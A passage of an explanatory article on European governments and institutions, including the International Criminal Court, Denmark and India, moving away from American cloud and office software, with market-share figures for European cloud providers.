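Europe was trying to reduce its dependence well before either case. In 2019, Germany and France announced Gaia-X, a project to set common standards for European cloud services. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein decided in April 2024 to move about 30,000 public employees off Microsoft's office software. The Dutch parliament passed motions calling for less reliance on American clouds in March 2025, two months before the report about Khan's email. Many Europeans already worried that American authorities could demand their data, which can happen without anyone losing an account.

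The International Criminal Court is the clearest case of a customer leaving because of a cut-off. In October 2025 it confirmed plans to replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, a German open-source package. Its staff had seen a colleague lose his account, and the United States had kept its sanctions on the court's judges.

Other moves have too many possible causes to attribute to a cut-off. Denmark's digital ministry announced in June 2025 that it would start leaving Microsoft's office software, a few weeks after the Khan report, but Trump was also demanding Greenland at the time. India moved the email of about 1.2 million government employees to Zoho, an Indian company. That contract dated from 2023, so the Nayara dispute can't have caused it, though it may have made ministers keener to promote Zoho.

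Spending shows little sign of a large shift to European providers so far. Synergy Research, a market-research company, found that their share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and stayed at about that level into 2025. Those figures end too soon to capture a reaction to Khan or Nayara, since a government can take years to move its systems. Microsoft evidently took the risk seriously even before the Khan report. In April 2025, it promised to go to court against any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe.
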